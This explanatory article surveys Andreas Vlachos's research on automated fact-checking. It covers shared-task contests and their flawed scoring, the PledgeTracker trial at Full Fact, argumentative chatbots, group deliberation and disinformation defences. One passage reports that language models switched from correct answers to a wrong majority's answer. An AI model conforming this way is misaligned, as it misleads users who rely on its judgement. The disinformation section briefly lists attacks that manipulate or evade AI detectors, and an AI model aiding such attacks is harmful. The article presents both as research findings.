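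Two problems make the 63% hard to interpret. For some of the newer claims, the supplied documents included journalists' fact-checks of the same claim, the kind of leak the dataset's designers had tried to prevent. The organisers removed these articles after the contest. The other problem was METEOR, the automatic score for evidence. Participants rated 278 samples of evidence by hand, and the correlation between METEOR and their ratings of how well the evidence covered the reference was 0.005. One system gave figures that contradicted the reference and still scored highly because the wording was similar. Submitting the same question several times could also raise a score slightly. The ranking of teams was more reliable, since the top teams also did well in the human ratings.

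*Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) proposed a replacement that compares facts instead of words. A language model splits the system's evidence and the reference evidence into single facts, then checks which facts in each set the other set supports. If the reference evidence supports three of the system's four facts, and the system's evidence supports three of the five reference facts, then precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and F1, which combines the two, is 0.67.

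Evidence can be sound without resembling the reference, so Ev2R has a second component, a smaller model that reads the claim with the system's evidence and estimates the probability of the correct verdict. If that probability is 0.9, the final score is the average of 0.67 and 0.9, or 0.78.

For evidence from the 2024 contest, the best version of Ev2R had a correlation of 0.50 with people's judgements of whether the evidence led to the same verdict as the reference, compared with −0.03 for the old measure. Adding redundant sentences changed Ev2R's recall by only 0.1%, compared with 26% for METEOR. But replacing words with synonyms lowered Ev2R's recall by 11%, even though the meaning had not changed.

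### The contests of 2025 and 2026

The organisers adopted only the recall part of Ev2R for the 2025 contest, so a system still got no credit for good evidence of a different kind. Under new rules, teams could use only open models, run on a machine that the organisers specified, with about a minute per claim (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). A team from the Czech Technical University in Prague won with 33.17% (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, 2025).

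The winners, Ullrich and Drchal (2025, *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*), gave a 14-billion-parameter model about 33 pages of source text and asked for the questions, answers and verdict in a single response. In their own tests on the development set, this model scored 0.42 and GPT-4o scored 0.40 in the same system, so the restriction to a small open model doesn't seem to have lowered their score much.

The choice of measure mattered far more. The organisers' baseline would have come first under the old score, with 0.50, but it tied for last under the new one, with 0.20. The Prague team would have come fifth out of seven under the old score, with 0.41.

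The 2026 contest, AVerImaTeC, moved on to claims that combine text with images, such as an old photograph presented as new. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,297 claims, 352 of them for testing. Teams could again use any model. HUMANE, the runner-up in both earlier contests, won with a score of 0.5455. ADA-AGGR came second with 0.5369, a difference of three claims.

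| Year | Claims | Models allowed | Measure of evidence | Winner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Text | Any | METEOR, pass mark 0.25 | TUDA_MAI | 63% |
| 2025 | Text, new test set | Open models, one minute per claim | Ev2R recall | CTU AIC (Prague) | 33% |
| 2026 | Text with images | Any | Ev2R recall, extended to images, pass mark 0.3 | HUMANE | 55% |

The claims, the rules and the measure all changed from year to year, so these scores are only useful for comparing teams within the same year. They don't show that fact-checking systems got worse in 2025 and then recovered.

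That comparison still had limits in 2026. Cao and colleagues asked participants to rate the evidence, and their ratings of coverage correlated with the automatic score at 0.31, compared with 0.50 between one human rater and another. The match was worst for the winner, whose evidence was all text, while some of the reference evidence included images. HUMANE also scored zero on claims with too little evidence. In *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, Ullrich and Drchal (2026) warn that the score is a problematic guide to real use because 78% of the test claims are false. Their own system came third, and its language model, GPT-5.1, cost about 1.3 cents per claim.

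High scores could also come from memorised answers, but the evidence for this is weak. HUMANE uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ends in January 2025. The system did better on the 22 test claims from after that date (73%) than on the older ones (53%), although 22 claims are too few to be conclusive. The newest models in the contest were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, so its results are weak evidence of how well later models would do.

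### PledgeTracker at Full Fact

Contests don't show whether a fact-checker would find a system useful. Vlachos's group had a chance to test this when the charity Full Fact decided to track about 300 promises in the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto. Unlike an ordinary claim, a promise changes status over time, so a fact-checker needs a dated list of events more than a single verdict.

*PledgeTracker* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that produces such a list. It searches Google for the promise, then uses a language model to write questions about the first results and searches again with those questions. The model learns how to write them from examples in the AVeriTeC dataset. GPT-4o then extracts events and dates from the pages and decides which events show progress or a lack of it. This last step matters because most of what the search finds is background. A fact-checker reviewed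 1,559 events that an early version had extracted for 50 promises and found only 27% useful.

Two Full Fact journalists used PledgeTracker in their daily work from June to September 2025 and judged 513 events. Of the events it marked as useful, 76% were. It kept about 84 of the 152 useful events (55%) and discarded the rest. It may have missed more, since the 152 excludes any that the search never found.

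The journalists learned from it about a little-reported High Court ruling against families challenging VAT on private school fees, and they updated their page. They also noticed that some event descriptions didn't match the source, which is why each description comes with a link.

In a comparison on 13 requests, PledgeTracker found 68% of the useful pages, Google alone found 15% and GPT-4o with web search found 2%. GPT-4o mostly failed to follow the time limit, and only one of its 61 links came from the right week. The comparison favors PledgeTracker because Chen and colleagues chose requests for which it had already found at least one useful event. The two journalists are also co-authors of the paper.

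Full Fact's staff describe the tool cautiously in *Full Fact*, a case study by JournalismAI, a journalism programme at the London School of Economics. They say it is 80% accurate, up from 50%, but do not say how they measured this. Fact-checkers review everything before publication. An early version of the tool counted a county council's plan to hire 17 teachers as progress on a national education promise. David Corney, a data scientist at the charity and co-author of the PledgeTracker paper, said Full Fact does not use AI for "the actual fact-checking" because "it's not very good at that".

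### Finding evidence and judging it

Most of these systems were designed mainly to search better. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, a group at the University of Ostrava examined whether search is where such systems fail. They ran one small open model on 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and the AVeriTeC dataset, first with a small collection of reference evidence and then with the full document collections.

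With the small collections, a single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Yet the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have supported or refuted, even though the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide in 15 of those 33 cases, and the program's safety rules overturned its verdict in the other 18. For example, the model reasoned correctly that a claim about Labor Day was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. The system was right on 65% of AVeriTeC claims and would have scored about six points higher without the rules.

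With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More elaborate methods, including an agent that chose its own searches, did not recover the loss. Ten models from eight families also declined to decide or had verdicts overturned when they judged identical evidence, so these problems are not limited to one model. The findings about search, however, come from a single model with 9 billion parameters, and a much larger one might search better.

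Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, thinks the best systems are already far beyond this. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026), posted on 23 November, he describes an agent that checked 82 photographs from X overnight without supervision. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox version only came out in June 2005. It also found an interview suggesting that the two first met around 2009.

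This is one practitioner's account of his own tool. Caulfield judged the results himself, gives no error rate, and says that a person still has to validate them. But he predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will supervise a process that AI mostly carries out. Many of his agent's successes came from finding that someone had debunked the same photograph years before. The AVeriTeC dataset was designed to exclude existing fact-checks of a claim from the evidence, but for a working journalist, finding one is often the quickest way to the answer.

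## What does he say about misinformation and the risks of AI?

Vlachos has made more modest predictions than Caulfield. In July 2017 he told Gates Cambridge that his programs could not match human journalists, but that people needed them because there were too few journalists to check everything online. He compared them to Google Translate, which people find useful even though nobody thinks it is as good as a human translator.

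He was more specific with Lucas Graves in *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2018 factsheet from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. Vlachos said it would be another five or ten years "at least" before he could do what PolitiFact and Full Fact do. A typical fact-check takes about a day, and he hoped to save some of that time by automating the simpler parts. His systems could check "Lesotho has a population of 2 million", but had difficulty checking "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa", which requires comparing it with every other country on the continent. The five-year forecast was right, judging by the AVeriTeC baseline's low score in 2023, but the ten-year forecast looks less likely to hold if Caulfield is right.

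In both interviews, Vlachos said that the most dangerous misinformation comes from sources people trust. He told Graves that "everybody says incorrect things", so researchers should have some models that ignore who made a claim, though he accepted that the source matters. Such a model still has to select trustworthy web pages as evidence. Vlachos lists the trustworthiness of evidence as future work in the slides for his talk "Fact-checking as a conversation".

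In 2017, Vlachos also took part in a panel on fake news and free speech at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum in Geneva and a lecture event on media and AI at the European Parliament, according to the outreach page of his website.

### Conversation as an alternative to verdicts

In February 2023, Vlachos told the Cambridge Department of Computer Science and Technology that sorting claims into true and false "can be too simplistic". His example was "I have never lost a game of chess", which is true but misleading if the speaker has never played. The AVeriTeC dataset's cherry-picking label covers such cases, but he doubted that verdicts were enough. He said that talking to people about misinformation, for example about vaccine safety, often helps them recognise it. He thought that learning what others think, and why, would probably work better than telling them they are wrong.

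Vlachos had held this view for some time. He was already giving the "conversation" talk in spring 2022, and the abstract of an earlier talk, from the language technology company Priberam, presents dialogue agents as an "alternative approach" to combatting misinformation. He takes Wikipedia as his model, calling it the most successful large-scale conversation online. He and Christine De Kock collected 7,425 disagreements between its editors, 201 of which escalated, and trained models to predict which disagreements would escalate. When he gave the "conversation" talk in Athens in April 2024, however, the abstract still presented fact-checking as key to reducing the impact of misinformation.

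### Opening up minds

Vlachos and colleagues at Cambridge, Sheffield, the Open University and Toshiba had already built chatbots for this kind of conversation. Their goal, described in *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (Farag, Brand and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2022), was to help people become more understanding of opposing views without necessarily changing their own. The topics were veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination.

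They began with 183 conversations in which participants thought they were talking to a bot but a postgraduate student was writing the replies. Five students did this work, choosing arguments mostly from Kialo, a debating website, and usually editing them to fit the conversation. The team then tested three bots:

- The argument bot retrieved arguments from the same collection and learned from the students' conversations how to use them.
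- The Wikipedia bot based its replies on passages from the encyclopedia.
- The control bot chatted about holidays and weekends, to show how much people's answers would change without any discussion of the topic.

Before and after the chat, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether people on the other side had good reasons for their position. If a meat-eater gave vegans a 3 before and a 4 after, the change was +1.

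| Conversation with | Conversations | Rating rose | Rating fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student posing as a bot | 120 | 35.8% | 11.7% | +0.35 |
| Argument bot | 150 | 24.0% | 10.7% | +0.22 |
| Wikipedia bot | 150 | 28.0% | 10.7% | +0.23 |
| Control bot | 50 | 12.2% | 8.2% | +0.08 |

Most people did not change their rating. Only the students produced a significantly larger change than the control bot, and the difference was only about a quarter of a point. The other two bots' results could be due to chance, so the department overstated the result when it said that the researchers had shown a positive effect for such systems. When participants rated their opponents' morality, the average change was zero for both bots and slightly positive for the control. The argument bot's one definite advantage over the Wikipedia bot was that people found it clearer and more engaging. This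 would matter outside an experiment, where people don't have to stay for ten minutes.

None of this measures whether people stopped believing anything false. In one conversation about vaccines, the Wikipedia bot confused shingles with the common cold, and the participant's rating of the other side still rose. The argument collection included 479 arguments from people in a study of anti-vaccination attitudes. A vaccinated person who decides that others have good reasons to refuse the vaccine counts as more open-minded by this measure, but may be no better informed. Farag and colleagues did not ask about belief in specific falsehoods, compare a conversation with a fact-checker's verdict, or test whether the effect lasted. Vlachos's view that conversation counters misinformation better than a verdict is therefore still a hypothesis.

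### Do groups reason better than individuals?

Vlachos's other line of research on conversation uses problems with a known answer, so that researchers can tell whether a discussion brought people closer to the truth. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) uses the Wason card selection task, a standard puzzle in the psychology of reasoning. For example, people might see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back.

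The right answer is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number.

In 500 groups of two to five people, each person answered a problem alone, discussed it in a chat for about five minutes and then answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 11% to 33%, and 64% of the groups improved on their members' original answers when partly correct choices received credit. In 43.8% of the groups that ended with a correct answer, nobody had chosen it at the start, so these groups were not simply copying their best member. However, Karadzhov and colleagues had no comparison group of people who thought again on their own, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. They also excluded 160 conversations that were too short, were of poor quality or had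 too few active participants.

*The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), by the same three researchers, examined what made discussions succeed. Vlachos reports in his slides that groups did better when they considered a wider range of ideas, even wrong ones, and that they tended to consider a wider range when people were asked about their reasons. This suggested the idea of a bot that would ask such questions without knowing the right answer itself.

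In *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (2025, published at a conference in 2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues tried a bot of this kind on a problem closer to misinformation. They gave 49 freelancers 14 three-paragraph news articles and asked which paragraph in each a machine had written. Participants first worked alone, then discussed the same articles in 20 groups. Half the groups had the bot, which found similar moments in earlier discussions and adapted the questions people had asked there.

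Discussion raised accuracy from 45.8% to 54.8% in the groups without the bot, and from 48.9% to 57.4% in the groups with it. Guessing would give 33%. The groups with the bot finished 2.67 points ahead, not a significant difference, and their members had already been three points ahead when working alone. The bot therefore does not seem to have improved accuracy.

With the bot, people wrote more messages, asked more questions about one another's reasons and considered more possible answers. They agreed on an answer 95% of the time, compared with 85% without it. In the groups that did badly, the bot often spoke after people had already decided, or they ignored it. Lee and colleagues used text from GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, which were already old in 2025, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to how well people would recognise text from newer models.

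Language models can also take part in discussions, and they too are open to group pressure. In *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024, published at a conference in 2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers because everyone before them had. For factual questions, the researchers kept only those that a model answered correctly on its own. They then asked each question again after showing the model the same wrong answer from up to nine other participants. In one example, the model correctly named Peterhouse as Cambridge's oldest college, then switched to King's when the others chose it.

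All the models they tested conformed to some extent, and were more likely to when they had been less confident in their original answer. Llama-3's accuracy hardly fell when the other participants gave a variety of wrong answers, so the pressure to conform came from the others agreeing with each other. One remedy was to add a dissenter, even one who was also wrong, which fits the finding about variety in human groups. The other was to replace the repeated answers with a one-line summary of what the group had chosen.

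These were small open models from 2024, with seven to nine billion parameters, and larger or newer ones may behave differently. But *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a separate study of models working together, also found conformity, and the size of the majority affected how strong it was. A model that conforms to a confident majority would be poorly suited to correcting a group's shared mistake.

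### Who would use a fact-checking system?

Vlachos has also criticised his own field for failing to explain how its systems would reduce misinformation. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) examined the introductions, and sometimes the abstracts, of 100 highly cited papers on fact-checking and related tasks. They looked in each paper for an account of who would use the system, what that person would do with it, and what evidence there was that this would help. In 82 of the papers, the aim was to limit misinformation.

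They judged 56% of the papers vague about the intended use. Some authors proposed to identify false claims but did not say what would happen next, such as whether a platform would delete a post, label it or pass it to a journalist. Others wrote only that they would fight misinformation, or left it unclear whether they meant to help fact-checkers or replace them. One example is Vlachos's own FEVER paper, whose introduction mentions a growing demand for verification, then presents the dataset without explaining who would use it.

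Even the clearer papers often proposed methods that did not fit their goals. Among those that aimed to replace professional fact-checkers, 81% relied on classifying claims and only 31% included a search for evidence. Finding and explaining evidence, however, is most of a fact-checker's work. Only 18% of the clear accounts of intended use, and none of the vague ones, cited research to show that the proposed use would work.

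Schlichtkrull and colleagues also criticised the belief that showing people evidence solves the problem, although their group's own scoring rules depend on evidence. Users may accept a source because the system ranked it first. They may count ten pages as ten confirmations when all ten repeat one source. Prejudice can also distort how people interpret accurate evidence, as in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where characters take a black man's running as a sign of guilt.

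They recommended that authors say who will use a system and how, consider users other than journalists, check that the method suits the goal, and test whether it works with the intended users. The PledgeTracker trial at Full Fact comes close to following this advice. The group has done less for the wider public, even though Vlachos said in 2017 that "everyone should have access to fact checking". He and Riedel had proposed the technology for ordinary citizens in 2014, but by 2023 citizen journalists had almost disappeared from the papers the team examined.

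The study may have missed intended uses that authors explained later in a paper, and choosing highly cited papers favours older work. The group returned to the subject in *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (2025), whose categories of use include triaging claims, replacing human fact-checkers and automatically removing false content.

### Disinformation as a cyberattack

The misinformation discussed so far could come from anyone, including people who believe it. In *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI*, Mazurczyk, Lee and Vlachos (2023) deal with disinformation, which they define as false information created with malicious intent. The article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in 2024. Wojciech Mazurczyk works at Warsaw University of Technology and Dongwon Lee at Pennsylvania State University.

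They use "disinformation 2.0" to mean false content that AI helps people to tailor to particular targets, make indistinguishable from real content and spread faster. They describe four kinds of attack. Attackers could use AI to generate convincing text or images, to alter existing material slightly so that detectors miss it, or to manipulate detection systems so that they promote false stories and demote real ones. They could also use it to plan how a story spreads through a social network while hiding the fake accounts that carry it.

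Mazurczyk and colleagues argue for treating this as a cyberattack, which calls for several layers of defence so that one layer can stop what another misses:

1. The social network detects false content and fake accounts, and checks the sources of news.
2. The internet provider blocks websites that are known to spread disinformation, as providers already do with phishing sites.
3. The user's browser or app looks for fake images and machine-written text, and warns people before they share a doubtful story.
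4. Users learn to recognise manipulation and get access to the tools that journalists use.

The layers would also exchange information. For example, a social network could mark a video as suspicious and leave the browser to examine it further. Mazurczyk and colleagues accept that some of this could invade users' privacy, and they suggest technical safeguards. They consider educating users the best long-term protection.

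Their model of success is the control of spam, which still exists but troubles people much less than it once did. The comparison is imperfect because hardly anyone wants spam, while people who share a false story often believe it and may resent a filter. The article is also a proposal and includes no test of whether the layers would work together.

Some of the article's proposals are in tension with Vlachos's other work. Mazurczyk and colleagues suggest lists of approved and blocked news sources, whereas in 2018 Vlachos wanted some models to judge claims without regard to their source. Mazurczyk and colleagues would also let social networks filter out disinformation. Two months before the article first appeared online, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had warned that automatically removing a message can drive it to other platforms or draw more attention to it.

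### AI risks beyond misinformation

Vlachos has taken part in wider discussions of AI, but there is less on record about his own views. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, he was a speaker at AI Hopes and Fears, an event on two double-decker buses in a Cambridge park. Members of the public talked to researchers for 15 minutes at a time about subjects such as work, health, education and security, according to the Accelerate Programme for Scientific Discovery (2023). KCESP, the centre for ethics and science that ran the event, asked visitors before and after whether they felt hopeful or fearful about AI. It reported that many changed their minds, though it was not trying to make them more hopeful. Neither organisation quotes Vlachos.

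In May 2024 Vlachos joined Kerry McInerney, who studies AI and gender, and Richard Diehl Martinez, a doctoral student working on smaller language models, on Gates Cambridge's podcast *Navigating the urgency of AI ethics* (2024). They discussed bias, misinformation, AI's environmental impact and the power of large technology companies. Gates Cambridge's summary, *The ethical implications of AI* (2024), mentions a need for open models, more competition and rules on transparency, but attributes these views to the panel rather than to individual speakers. Vlachos also lists a podcast interview on automated fact-checking for SAUFEX, a European project on foreign disinformation. He appears to have made no public statement on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.
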